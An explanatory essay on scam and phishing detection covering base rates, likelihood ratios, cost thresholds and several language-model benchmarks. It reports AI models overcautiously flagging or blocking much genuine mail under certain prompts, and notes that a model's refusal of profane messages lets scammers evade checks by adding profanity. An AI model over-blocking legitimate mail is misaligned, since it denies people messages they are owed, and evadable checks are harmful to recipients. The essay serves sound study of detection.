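# Flagging scams when legitimate senders behave like scammers

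## What a scam flag means and when it is worth raising

A scam detector estimates whether a message is a scam, meaning an attempt to get money or information from someone by deceiving them about who is asking or what they will get. Email spam filters are one example. Phone networks and social platforms also run detectors, and people can paste a suspicious message into a large language model and ask whether it is a scam. Detectors use two kinds of evidence. Content signals are the message's wording, tone, offer and request. Provenance signals concern where the message came from, and include a verified identity, the sending domain, a registration and the sender's past behaviour.

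Honest organisations give these detectors a good deal of trouble, because they often write the way scammers do. Here are two text messages, both invented, from a water company that is also invented:

> Harrow Valley Water: we could not collect your June payment of £48.20. Please pay through the link below by Friday to avoid a late fee.

> Harrow Valley Water: we could not collect your June payment of £48.20. Please pay through the link below within 24 hours to avoid disconnection.

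The company sent the first message and a thief sent the second. It could as easily have been the other way round, since water companies do threaten disconnection and a patient thief might well give the customer until Friday. The company's text is a scam-like genuine message, meaning one that comes from the named sender and is not fraudulent, but has the deadline, the threat and the request to click and pay that are also common in scams.

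### Authentic and honest

The question "is this a scam?" runs two others together. A message is authentic if the person or body named as the sender really sent it. It is honest if the offer or request is what it claims to be. A message can pass either test and fail the other, which gives four combinations (all the examples are invented):

| | Honest | Not honest |
|---|---|---|
| **Authentic** | The water company asks a customer for money the customer owes. | An investment firm writes under its own name, from its own domain, and promises 4% a month that it has no way of earning. |
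| **Not authentic** | A tenant emails the whole building in the landlord's name to announce that the water will be off on Tuesday, and on Tuesday it is off. | A thief writes as the water company and pockets the payment. |

Both messages in the right-hand column are scams, so a detector is correct to flag either. The tenant's email is odd, but it takes nothing from anyone. Anyone who labels test messages by sender alone will label the investment firm's letter genuine and then penalize a detector for catching it.

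Provenance signals are evidence of whether a message is authentic, but not of whether it is honest. Under the DKIM standard, the sending domain attaches a cryptographic signature to an email that the receiving server can check. A valid signature establishes which domain signed the message and that the signed parts arrived unaltered. As Hansen points out in *DomainKeys Identified Mail*, it does not imply that anything in the message is true, even when the signing domain matches the address in the "From" line. CircleID's *Three Myths About DKIM* notes that spammers can sign their mail too. DMARC, a companion standard updated by Levine (2026) in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, lets a domain's owner enable receivers to validate that mail under its name is a proper use of the domain, and the investment firm would pass both checks.

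Provenance signals can also mislead about whether a message is authentic. In an account takeover, a fraudster writes from a real person's or organisation's own account, so the domain, signature and sending history are all genuine even though the named sender did not write the message. Such messages are hard enough to detect that some designers exclude them. *CyberCane* (Hakim, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) describes a phishing detector for hospitals and other organisations with strict privacy rules, and it puts fully authenticated mail from compromised accounts outside the detector's scope.

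### How often a flag is right

Recall is the share of all scams that a detector flags. A false positive is a genuine message flagged as a scam, and the false-positive rate is the share of genuine messages that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are scams. The base rate is the share of all checked messages that are scams.

Developers usually report recall and the false-positive rate. Someone looking at a flagged message needs precision, which depends on the base rate as well:

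$$\text{precision} = \frac{b \cdot r}{b \cdot r + (1-b) \cdot f}$$

Here b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. The effect of b is large. Take an invented service that handles 100,000 messages a day:

| Scams among 100,000 messages | Recall | False-positive rate | Scams caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1 in 1,000) | 95% | 1% | 95 | 999 | 9% |
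| 50,000 (half) | 95% | 1% | 47,500 | 500 | 99% |
| 100 | 100% | 1% | 100 | 999 | 9% |
| 100 | 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

The top two rows use the same detector. On a test set that is half scams, 99 of every 100 flags are right. On the live service, where one message in a thousand is a scam, about ten flags in eleven are on genuine mail. Perfect recall barely changes that, because the 999 false alarms remain. Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold brings precision close to one half, which many people would still find poor.

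A message without a flag, on the other hand, is very probably genuine. The detector in the top row misses five scams among the 98,906 messages it lets through, or about one in 20,000, though 999 in 1,000 messages were genuine before screening.

The standard statement of this problem in computer security is Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), which concerns software that watches computers for break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small site whose machines write a million log records a day, about twenty of which come from two break-ins. Even if the software catches every break-in, it needs a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two in three alarms to be real. If it catches only 70% of break-ins at the same false-positive rate, 58% of alarms are still real, so the share of real alarms depends mostly on the false-positive rate. If the site's one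 security officer tolerates 100 false alarms a day, about 2% of alarms are real.

Axelsson expected the officer to stop reacting well before that. No one had tested this for intrusion detection, so the evidence came from studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time.

The clearest recent measurement for phishing is in *PhreshPhish* (Dalton, Pargi and colleagues, 2025), which covers phishing web pages, the fake login and payment pages that scam messages link to. It measures precision at 90% recall on test sets with base rates from 24% down to 0.05%. Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted without examples, reached 93.5% precision when 24% of the pages were phishing, 7.2% at a base rate of 0.1%, and 3.9% at 0.05%. A smaller text model trained on the paper's own data reached 97.5%, 15.6%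 and 8.9% at the same three base rates.

Solving the formula for the false-positive rate gives between 1% and 2% for Gemini and between about 0.5% and 0.8% for the trained model, so the 1% in the invented example is realistic. Stronger models have appeared since and may well have lower rates, but the same calculation applies to them. The test set's base rate also hides the difference between the two detectors. They look nearly equal when 24% of pages are phishing, but at 0.1% the trained model raises about five false alarms for each phishing page it catches, and Gemini raises about thirteen.

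Dalton and colleagues found that most public data sets have a far higher share of phishing pages than is realistic. They name three published detectors, Phishpedia, ChatPhishDetector and PhishAgent, whose test sets were half phishing. They attribute most of the strong results in the literature to these high base rates.

Unaided people do worse than either model. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), 30 participants each judged 146 workplace emails. They recognised 74.7% of the phishing emails and called 11.2% of the legitimate ones phishing. At those rates, users of the 100,000-message service would catch 75 scams and raise about 11,200 false alarms, a precision of about 0.7%. People don't behave quite this way with their own inboxes, and those asked to look for phishing are presumably readier to see it. Still, a person's sense that a message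 looks wrong is weak evidence when nearly all messages are genuine.

### What a deadline is worth as evidence

The same arithmetic applies to a single cue within a message. The likelihood ratio of a signal, whether a cue or a detector's flag, is the share of scams that carry it divided by the share of genuine messages that carry it. Multiplying the odds of fraud before seeing the signal by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. A flag from the first detector in the table has a likelihood ratio of 95% divided by 1%, or 95, so it turns odds of 1 to 999 into odds of 95 to 999.

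Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60% of scams and 6% of genuine messages set a deadline. The ratio is then 10, and a deadline raises the probability of fraud from 0.1% to about 1%, which makes it a useful clue but far from proof. Now suppose that, among messages from utilities, tax offices and ticket sellers, or from scammers posing as them, half of the genuine ones set a deadline. The ratio drops to 1.2, and a deadline raises the probability only from 0.1% to 0.12%. If 60% of the genuine messages set one, the ratio would be 1 and the deadline would carry no information. Above 60%, a deadline would be slight evidence that the message is genuine, however alarming it sounded.

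*Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a study of personalised phishing emails written by language models, collected participants' comments on what made the messages credible or suspect. Of the comments that cited urgency or pressure as a reason to trust or distrust a message, 52.4% took it as a sign that the message was real and 47.6% as a warning. One participant thought harder about an email because it threatened delays after 48 hours, and another asked why there should be any pressure. These percentages describe reactions, not how often urgency appears in real and fraudulent mail, so they do not give the likelihood ratio. They do suggest that people who are told to "watch for urgency" have also received plenty of honest mail with deadlines.

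Several weak cues can add up to strong evidence, but only if they are independent. Suppose a deadline has a likelihood ratio of 10, a request for payment also 10, and a link 3. Multiplying these gives 300, which raises the probability that a message with all three is a scam from 0.1% to 23%. But the three also appear together in genuine mail, because an overdue bill needs all of them. If all three appear in 30% of scams and 1% of genuine messages, the correct combined ratio is 30 and the probability is 3%. A person or model that counts each warning sign as independent evidence will be far too confident that the message is a scam.

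### Where the false alarms come from

An overall false-positive rate averages over very different kinds of genuine mail. Suppose that 5% of genuine messages are scam-like and the detector flags 40% of them, but only 0.5% of the rest. In the 100,000-message service, 4,995 genuine messages are scam-like and produce 1,998 false alarms, while the other 94,905 produce about 475. The scam-like 5% of genuine messages therefore cause 81% of the false alarms.

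The overall false-positive rate in this example is about 2.5%, five times what a tester would measure on ordinary mail without the scam-like messages. If scam-like messages grow to 10% of the genuine mail, say in the week when annual bills go out, the rate rises to about 4.5% without any change to the detector. Improving the detector on ordinary mail can remove at most a fifth of the false positives.

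Filter developers recognised the problem early. SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter, has offered a public collection of test mail since 2002, with the genuine mail ("ham") split into easy and hard parts. The hard part holds 250 messages, about 6% of the genuine mail, that are formatted like spam or contain "spammish-sounding" phrases. SpamAssassin's *Corpus Policy* says it is very important for anyone assembling test mail to include commercial-sounding messages that are not spam. The whole collection is about 31% spam, so it addresses the mix of genuine mail but not the base rate.

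More recently, Adnan, Manjunath and Khare (2026) tested a scam detector on scam-like genuine messages in their paper *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory*. The detector uses several language-model agents to follow a conversation over many turns. It raised four false alarms on 150 ordinary genuine conversations, or 2.7%. The researchers then wrote 76 genuine conversations that open the way scams do, such as bank fraud alerts, recruiters' approaches, relatives asking for help, wrong-number texts and people coordinating a gift-card purchase. They left out every link, phone number and email address so that the detector could judge only the content. It flagged five, or 6.6%.

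The direction is as expected, but the numbers are small. The 95% intervals overlap, running from 1.0% to 6.7% for the ordinary set and from 2.8% to 14.5% for the scam-like one. The bank alert, recruiter, marketplace and support conversations, nine or ten of each, produced no false alarms, and two of the five errors were on wrong-number chats. Adnan and colleagues call 6.6% a realistic upper bound for false alarms in use. That seems too confident for 76 conversations that the researchers wrote themselves, particularly when their interval reaches 14.5%. They do say that a firm figure will need genuine conversations from the channels scammers use.

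The researchers also tested the system without the component that checks whether the phone numbers, links and addresses in a message belong to the brand it names. Recall stayed at 98.4%, but false alarms on the 150 ordinary conversations rose from four to ten. The check therefore helped by clearing genuine messages whose content alone looked suspicious, without catching any extra scams.

People also find it hard to judge genuine messages that look like scams. Adnan and colleagues asked 100 participants to judge 12 conversations without help. They identified 73.5% of the scams but recognised only 49.5% of the genuine conversations as safe, with "not sure" counted as a wrong answer. The conversations they disagreed about most were often genuine.

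*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends running checks only at high-value decision points, because scams make up a larger share of the traffic there and precision improves. This is sensible, but the improvement depends on the false-positive rate staying low at those points. Suppose the invented service checks only messages that ask for money, and that these are 2,000 of the 100,000 and include all 100 scams, a base rate of 5%. A false-positive rate of 1% would give 19 false alarms and a precision of 83%. But genuine messages look most like scams when they ask for money. If the detector flags 40% of the genuine ones, it raises 760 false alarms and precision is 11%, hardly better than when it checked all mail. To predict its precision, the service has to measure its false-positive rate on genuine payment requests, not on all mail.

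### The probability at which to act

A low precision does not by itself make a flag a bad idea. That depends on what each kind of error costs. Let p be the probability that a message is a scam. Flagging does harm only if the message is genuine, so the expected cost of a flag is (1 − p) times C_FP, the cost of a false positive. Leaving the message alone does harm only if it is a scam, so the expected cost of that is p times C_FN, the cost of a missed scam. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

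$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} < p\,C_{FN}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

The fraction on the right is the threshold, the estimated probability of fraud above which a system should act. Elkan (2001) set out the general rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, and Ling and Sheng (2008) give this derivation step by step in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*. If the two errors cost the same, the threshold is 50%. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) explains that ranking detectors by plain accuracy therefore assumes equal costs, which is seldom true of scams.

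In an invented example, a missed scam costs its recipients £200 on average, counting the many who ignore it, and blocking a genuine bill costs £20 in late fees and phone calls. Blocking is then worthwhile when the probability of fraud is above 20 / 220, or about 9%. A warning label on a genuine bill costs much less, say 50p of the reader's attention, but it prevents fewer losses because some people pay anyway. If a label stops four losses in five, it saves £160 per scam and is worthwhile above 0.5 / 160.5, or about 0.3%, which is some thirty times lower than the threshold for a block.

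Blocking everything flagged by the detector with 9% precision would save £19,000 a day on 95 scams but cost £19,980 on 999 genuine messages, a net loss of £980. Labelling the same messages would save £15,200 and cost about £500. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* similarly argues that, in phone fraud, a callback before a large transfer can justify more false alarms than blocking routine calls would.

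A system that can both label and block should compare the two directly. At these prices, blocking is better than labeling only when the probability of a scam is above about 33%, because below that the label already prevents most of the loss at little cost. The service should therefore do nothing below 0.3%, label between 0.3% and 33%, and block above that. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) proves a similar three-band result for a medical setting where the middle action is review by a person. It also shows that the middle band disappears if review costs too much.

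The rule rests on two assumptions. One is that the detector's probabilities are calibrated, so that one in ten of the messages it gives a 10% chance of fraud really is a scam. Many detectors rank messages well but give inaccurate probabilities. Some of this error is easy to correct. A detector trained on data that is half scams will give probabilities suited to that base rate, and Elkan proves a formula for converting them to another. A score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and where one message in a thousand is a scam, those odds become 9 to 999, or 0.9%. A score of 99.9% becomes 50%. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) identifies the main practical merit of calibration as knowing where to move the threshold when the base rate or the costs change.

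Elkan's formula assumes that only the base rate has changed and that genuine messages look the same in the new setting as in the old one, which is often false. Hakim and colleagues set the thresholds of several trained phishing classifiers to flag 1% of the genuine mail in older public collections. On a 2025 collection, the same thresholds flagged between 20.2% and 22.9% of the genuine mail. A hospital with 10,000 genuine emails a day would get about 2,000 false alarms instead of the 100 it had planned for. The classifiers still ranked phishing above genuine mail quite well, and a threshold chosen on the new mail would have worked. Ling and Sheng note that an accurate ranking is enough if one finds the threshold by trial on labelled examples. But the examples have to come from the mail the detector will face, and a hospital's privacy rules make those hard to collect.

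CyberCane scores an email only by its similarity to known phishing. The rationale is that one phishing campaign reaches many organisations, while genuine mail differs between them. With 86.4% recall, this reduced the false-positive rate to 5.4%, which is much better but still five times the allowed rate.

The rule also assumes that all errors of the same kind are equally harmful. This is false for card payments, Elkan's own example, because approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of the payment. With Elkan's illustrative figures, the bank should refuse a 50-dollar payment when the probability of fraud passes 23%, and a 1,000-dollar payment when it passes about 4%, so it can be right to refuse a payment that is probably legitimate.

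False labels also do more harm as they accumulate. The first one on a water bill takes a moment's attention, but at 9% precision a reader sees about ten false labels for every true one, and after a few weeks may ignore them all. The label then saves much less than £160 per scam, and the threshold for showing it ought to rise. Adnan and colleagues had 45 people use their detector, and participants chose a safe action after 86.7% of its scam warnings. The study was a single session with no money at stake and about as many warnings as all-clears, so it gives little idea of how people would respond after months of use.

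Finally, someone has to decide whose costs go into the formula. When a filter hides a genuine bill, the customer pays the late fee and the water company handles the complaint. The email provider that chose the threshold bears neither cost, and it may assume a much smaller C_FP than the customer or the water company would.

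## Language models judging a message from its text alone

Someone who pastes a worrying text message into a chatbot gives it little besides the words, leaving out the sender's number and any earlier messages in the thread. If the model answers wrongly, it may have misread the message, or the words may not have contained the answer. Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models on this task in *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*. Their collection of messages, ScamBenchmark, helps to distinguish these two causes.

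### Messages that experts could not decide

ScamBenchmark has 2,742 samples from three sources. Some are Reddit posts asking whether a message is a scam. Others come from Google image searches for phrases such as "fake delivery SMS". The rest are screenshots of legitimate messages, which the researchers paid people to submit through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Software extracted the text from the images, and annotators labelled each sample scam, clean or uncertain. "Uncertain" means even expert annotators could not decide without outside facts, such as the sender's address or where a link leads. A security company also ran some of the experiments on its own, much larger collection.

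| Source | Samples | Scam | Clean | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 1,270 | 716 | 118 | 436 (34%) |
| Image searches | 615 | 300 | 151 | 164 (27%) |
| Paid contributors | 857 | 279 | 376 | 202 (24%) |
| All of ScamBenchmark | 2,742 | 1,295 | 645 | 802 (29%) |
| Security company's data | 59,991 | 31,081 | 9,374 | 19,536 (33%) |

None of these messages are ordinary mail. People post messages on Reddit because they are already unsure about them, so a high share of uncertain samples is expected there. But the annotators were also unsure about a quarter of the messages from paid contributors, which were supposed to be legitimate.

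The researchers asked contributors for legitimate messages, but the annotators labelled a third of the submissions as scams. Contributors may have sent in scams, through carelessness or because the scams had fooled them, or the annotators may have mistaken genuine messages for scams. Topcuoglu and colleagues do not say which. If the annotators were wrong, the benchmark rewards a model for repeating their mistake. Strictly, a score on ScamBenchmark measures agreement with expert readers, who had no record of who sent each message.

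The uncertain samples are the most informative part of the collection, and the two invented texts from Harrow Valley Water would belong among them. If the text of such messages gives no evidence either way, a model that must answer "scam" or "clean" will flag genuine ones at the same rate as scams. To catch 90% of the scams among them, it must also flag 90% of the genuine messages, so its flag has a likelihood ratio of 1.

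This also limits overall accuracy. Let u be the share of messages that the text cannot decide, and q the share of those that are scams. The best possible judge is right about all the other messages, and on the undecidable ones always gives whichever answer is more often true:

$$\text{accuracy} \le (1-u) + u \cdot \max(q,\ 1-q)$$

If 29% of messages are undecidable from their text and half of those are scams, a judge's accuracy can't exceed about 85%. If two thirds of them are scams, the same share as among the samples the annotators did decide, the ceiling rises to about 90%, but a judge reaches it only by flagging every undecidable message, including all the genuine ones. Raising the ceiling takes facts from outside the message, not better reading of the text.

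A model may be able to exceed the ceiling the formula gives, because it may recognize a script it has seen many times in a message that an annotator can't classify. For *Read This Paper to Get \$50 Million*, Lu and Butler (2026) collected 175,430 scam messages and conversations that people had posted on Reddit, and found 2,646 near-copies of one fake delivery notice that asks the reader to confirm an address through a link. A single copy might be from a real courier, but a model that has seen hundreds of them has better grounds for suspicion, at least until couriers adopt similar wording.

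A model may also answer "uncertain", as ScamBenchmark allows. That can be the correct answer, but the user still does not know whether the message is a scam.

### Results for each label

The nine models are two from Mistral, four from Meta's Llama 3 family, and three from OpenAI: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and one listed in the paper as "ChatGPT 4o1", apparently o1. All date from 2023 or 2024, and much stronger models have come out since.

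The main score is micro-F1, which here equals the share of messages labelled correctly. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and micro-F1 pools all three labels before computing it. Each wrong answer counts as a false positive for the label the model gave and a miss for the correct label, so pooled precision and recall both equal the share of correct answers. The best results were 64.1%, for o1 with a plain instruction, and 65.3%, for the largest Llama model (Llama 3.1 70B) after ten worked examples, compared with 47% for answering "scam" every time.

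The table shows results for five of the models under two prompts, one a plain instruction and the other with a list of common signs of a scam. The last three columns show recall for each label, the share of messages with that label that the model recognised.

| Model | Prompt | Micro-F1 | Scam | Clean | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | plain | 48.2% | 98.5% | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | list of signs | 56.0% | 81.5% | 65.4% | 7.4% |
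| GPT-4 Turbo | plain | 57.3% | 82.9% | 11.0% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | list of signs | 63.1% | 92.2% | 57.2% | 20.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | plain | 61.0% | 91.9% | 42.6% | 25.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | list of signs | 63.1% | 86.9% | 70.2% | 18.8% |
| GPT-4o | plain | 61.6% | 87.8% | 32.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o | list of signs | 60.8% | 88.6% | 28.2% | 42.1% |
| o1 | plain | 64.1% | 92.4% | 58.3% | 22.9% |
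| o1 | list of signs | 62.6% | 93.1% | 55.3% | 19.2% |

With the plain prompt, five of the nine models caught more than 90% of the scams. Llama 3 8B caught the most, but its recall and precision imply that it labelled about 2,640 of the 2,742 messages as scams. It correctly identified only 12 of the 645 clean messages.

A model can also have low recall on clean messages because it rarely commits to an answer. Mistral's smaller model, when prompted to argue both sides first, recognised only 9% of the clean messages because it answered "uncertain" to nearly everything. It labelled about 150 messages as scams and was wrong about 18 or so of them, so it would do users little harm, though it would also give them little help. The share of clean messages that a model fails to recognise is therefore only an upper limit on its false-positive rate, and the published scores do not show how many of those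 messages the model called scams.

The scores for o1 imply that it wrongly labelled about 620 messages as scams. It failed to recognise only 269 clean messages as clean, so at least 350 of the 620 must be messages that the annotators had found undecidable, which makes these its largest group of errors. A stronger model may well misjudge fewer of the clean messages, but it has no more information about the undecidable ones than o1 had.

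The results by type of scam have a similar gap, because Topcuoglu and colleagues do not break down the clean messages in the same way. o1 caught 120 of 121 fake delivery notices and 83 of 84 fake invoices, but only 67 of 92 shopping scams, whose text can look like a genuine shop's. Without o1's error rate on genuine invoices, a reader cannot tell from its near-perfect recall on fake ones how worried to be when it flags an invoice.

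On the company's data, which tested whether the results carry over to new messages, Llama 3.1 70B scored 59.6%, close to its 61.0% on the public samples. The researchers had also trained BERT, a much smaller language model from 2018, on 1,200 labelled samples. It scored 59% on a test set from the same source but 39.3% on the company's data, where answering "scam" every time would score 52%. They also tried every combination of the language models, and none beat the plain prompt, as one would expect if many of the errors occurred because no model had the necessary facts.

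### What the prompt changed

The list of common signs has twelve entries, including unsolicited contact, urgency, offers that are too good to be true and poor spelling. Although these are reasons for suspicion, the list made several models better at recognising clean messages. This is probably because the smaller Llama models treated almost anything as a scam when given only a plain instruction, and the list let them clear messages that showed none of the signs. GPT-4o and o1, which presumably considered such signs already, did slightly worse with the list.

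Topcuoglu and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their prompts differ in more than the list of signs. The prompt with the list also casts the model as an assistant that helps to detect fraud. But the prompt that asks for arguments on both sides has the same opening without the list, and with that prompt Llama 3 8B recognised only 10.9% of the clean messages, against 65.4% with the list. The list itself probably caused most of the difference.

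GPT-4 Turbo's improvement is doubtful. Its micro-F1 rose by almost six points, but the number of messages it wrongly labelled as scams also rose, from about 530 to about 710. Both increased because it gave fewer "uncertain" answers, about 310 instead of about 1,040.

A list of this kind also can't help much with genuine messages that look like scams, because they show the signs on the list. One entry is "official-looking communications", which describes every real letter from a bank. Another is "unverified sources", which a model cannot check from the text.

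Another prompt asked for the best argument on each side and an answer of "uncertain" when the two were about equally convincing. This had the opposite effect on GPT-4 Turbo, making it less likely to label a message a scam. The model wrongly labelled only about 190 messages as scams, but its recall on scams fell from 82.9% to 64.1%. o1's results hardly changed.

The researchers also looked up the links in each message on ScamAdviser, a service that rates how trustworthy websites are, and added the verdicts to the prompt. GPT-4 Turbo's recall on scams fell to just 10.5%. One possible reason is that the link in a scam often has no bad rating yet, and the model treated a missing warning as a sign that the message was safe. Data from Lu and Butler make this plausible. They ran 31,288 links from scam messages through VirusTotal, a service that pools the verdicts of more than 70 antivirus tools.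 None of the tools had ever analysed 22,344 of the links, and none had flagged 64% of the rest.

### False positives in other tests

Other tests report false-positive rates on genuine messages from 0.3% to 60.2%. The models differ, and so do the messages each team counted as genuine. The choice of messages largely determines what the rates can show.

Chan and Chan (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection*, tested GPT-4 on synthetic scam messages and legitimate ones. On its own, it flagged 17.2% of the legitimate messages and missed 7.3% of the scams. They then let it retrieve similar examples from a collection of known scams, each labeled with warning signs such as urgent language or a threat to lock an account. With these examples, it flagged 3.5% of the legitimate messages and missed 5.8% of the scams. This raised the likelihood ratio of a flag from about 5 to about 27,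 but most flags would still be false when scams are rare.

Retrieving similar examples is the same idea as CyberCane's scoring by similarity to known phishing, and it has the same weakness. A genuine message that resembles no known scam is easier to clear. But the collection includes notices that a password reset is under way or that a bank has blocked a transfer, and real companies send almost identical ones. The retrieved examples would make those genuine notices look more suspicious.

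Chan and Chan call their results preliminary, and they don't say how many messages they tested or where the legitimate ones came from. Many of the scams in the retrieval collection have the words "FAKE LINK" where a web address would be. If the test scams do too, a model could identify those scams from these words alone.

*An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (Kim, Gim and colleagues, 2026), a project with the Korean police, reports the highest false-positive rate for a general-purpose model. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled 351 of 1,426 legitimate conversations as scams (24.6%), while GPT-4o labelled 38 (2.7%). The conversations are in Korean and are not text messages. They include financial consultations, everyday talk and simulated calls from police officers to citizens. The simulated calls are a useful test because phone scammers often pose as the police, but the results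 do not show how many of Gemini's errors were on those calls. Both models are now old. The ninefold difference between them on the same conversations shows that a false-positive rate applies to a particular model on particular messages, so no single rate should be quoted for language models in general.

Kim and colleagues also trained smaller models on their own data. Two of these, with around 11 billion parameters each, called only four of the 1,426 items scams, a rate of 0.3%. Training worked less well for some models: a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters reached 86% accuracy and one with a billion reached 63%, against 99% for the best two. The 0.3% rate may not hold for other messages. The scams came from police files and most of the genuine conversations from unrelated public collections, so a trained model could succeed partly by learning which archive a transcript came from.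 BERT's fall from 59% to 39% on the company's data shows that performance can drop when the messages change.

Lu and Butler got the opposite result from training. A version of a Mistral model that its developers had trained on synthetic fraud transcripts flagged 60.2% of the harmless texts. Kim and colleagues had included thousands of genuine conversations in their training data, including the simulated police calls, to keep false positives down. This may explain some of the difference, though the two teams also tested on very different material.

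The Mistral model was one of four in Lu and Butler's test. The others were two general-purpose Llama models and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and which is far newer than anything in ScamBenchmark. All four received a short prompt, meant to resemble what an ordinary user would type, and had to answer "scam" or "not scam". GPT-5 missed 18.8% of the scams. Llama 3.3, an older model, missed 6.9% and flagged 0.5% of the harmless texts. Lu and Butler conclude that language models are still too ready to flag genuine messages. But only the Mistral model's results support this, since they describe the other three models' false-positive rates as relatively low.

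However, those low rates are weak evidence of how the models would judge bills and bank alerts. The harmless texts came from Topical-Chat, a collection of conversations about general subjects rather than matters like overdue payments.

Every model did worst on wrong-number scams, which open with a friendly message apparently meant for someone else and ask for money only much later. Templated scams about parcels or unpaid road tolls were among the easiest to catch. Adnan and colleagues' detector also raised false alarms on genuine wrong-number chats. When a stranger writes "Hi Anna, are we still on for Thursday?", nothing in the text shows whether it is a mistake or a scam, and evidence appears only if the recipient replies. GPT-5's misses are thus partly undecidable messages, like those in ScamBenchmark, for which it had to choose one of two answers.

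The commercial service through which Lu and Butler used GPT-5 refused to process 6,149 of the scam messages, about 3.5%, because of profanity and other "inappropriate content". GPT-5 therefore never judged these messages, and a scammer could exploit the refusals by adding profanity.

### How often genuine mail sounds urgent

How much weight a model should give to urgency depends on how often genuine messages are urgent too. *Constructing and Benchmarking* (Tóth, Bisztray and Dubniczky, 2025) presents a collection of phishing, spam and legitimate emails, many of them recent, that could help measure this. Each email has labels for its emotional appeal, such as urgency, fear, greed or authority, so anyone can download the collection and count the urgent genuine emails. The paper doesn't give this count, and its results on emotional appeal concern how well models assign the labels.

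Language models can judge a message from its text alone, but only roughly. Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled a whole collection of emails after doing best in a trial on 100 that two experts had also labelled. Its labels matched the experts' exactly on 25% of those emails. On average, 60% of the labels used by either the model or the experts were used by both. The prompt told the model that it was a phishing analyst, which may have inclined it to find pressure in ordinary mail. A count based on these labels would need checking by hand before anyone used it to set a likelihood ratio.

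The same model then sorted the emails into phishing, spam and valid. It also received the sender's address and the links, so this was not quite a test of text alone. It labeled 66.9% of the original emails correctly, and rewording the emails with other language models changed that by less than a percentage point. The F1 score was 0.94 for phishing, 0.64 for valid mail and 0.21 for spam.

Tóth and colleagues attribute most of the errors to confusion between phishing and spam, but merging the two categories, which removes such errors, raised accuracy only to 69.5% in their own results. The model still mistook unwanted mail for wanted mail, or the reverse, in the other 30% of emails, in large part by accepting spam as valid. Much spam is advertising that the named company really sent and that describes a real offer. Letting such a message through should not count as an error for a scam detector.

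A smaller collection, the *Spanish phishing and legitimate email dataset with technical and psychological annotations* (2026), has 731 phishing and 664 legitimate emails from its compilers' own inboxes, annotated for persuasion techniques. Dividing the share of phishing emails that are urgent by the share of legitimate emails that are urgent would give a likelihood ratio for urgency, though only for the kinds of mail that a few Spanish-speaking researchers receive.

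## Email assistants that check the sender's domain

In ScamBenchmark, the models saw only the text of a message. An email assistant can also see the domain names in the sender's address and in any links. Its mistakes can do more harm, since some assistants open links and send replies without anyone checking. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, used a test called PhishNChips to measure how language models handle 2,000 emails, half of them phishing.

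### The same models under different instructions

Litvak ran 11 models under ten system prompts. A system prompt is the standing instruction a company gives a model before any email arrives, and the user usually doesn't see it. Every model judged every email under every prompt, for a total of 220,000 judgments. The models were fast and fairly cheap ones that a company might use to sort mail, including GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model received the sender, subject, text and full web addresses, and answered 1 to go ahead with the link or 0 to leave it alone.

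The phishing emails contain real links from PhishTank and OpenPhish, two feeds of human-verified phishing links. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the text around them. The legitimate emails are also synthetic and cover eight everyday kinds, such as receipts, shared files, meeting invitations and parcel tracking.

Six of the prompts range from cautious to permissive. The "security first" prompt includes the instruction to "err on the side of caution", while "efficiency first" gives the model the role of assistant to a busy boss who dislikes delays. The middle columns of the table are averages over the 11 models, and the last column is calculated from those averages.

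| System prompt | Phishing let through | Genuine mail blocked | Likelihood ratio of a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security first | 7% | 57% | 1.6 |
| Balanced | 30% | 30% | 2.3 |
| Trust the workplace context | 37% | 32% | 2.0 |
| Helpful | 40% | 36% | 1.7 |
| Bare task | 43% | 23% | 2.5 |
| Efficiency first | 55% | 26% | 1.7 |

The prompts had a much larger effect on how much mail the models blocked than on how well they distinguished phishing from genuine mail. Where one email in a thousand is phishing, a likelihood ratio of 2.5 raises the probability of fraud from 0.1% to 0.25%. In the hypothetical service with 100,000 messages a day, the security-first prompt would catch 93 of the 100 scams and block about 57,000 genuine messages.

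These are very high false-positive rates for receipts and meeting invitations, and the wording of the prompts may partly explain them. Several prompts ask whether the user should click the link. A cautious model can advise against clicking a newsletter link without thinking the newsletter is a fraud, but Litvak's scoring counts all such advice as a false positive.

Individual models varied much more than the averages. Across the six prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 94.6% of the phishing but also blocked 81.2% of the genuine mail, so a block from it was very weak evidence of phishing. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 57.5% of the phishing and blocked 9.8% of the genuine mail. GPT-4o-mini let through under 1% of the phishing with one prompt and 97% with another.

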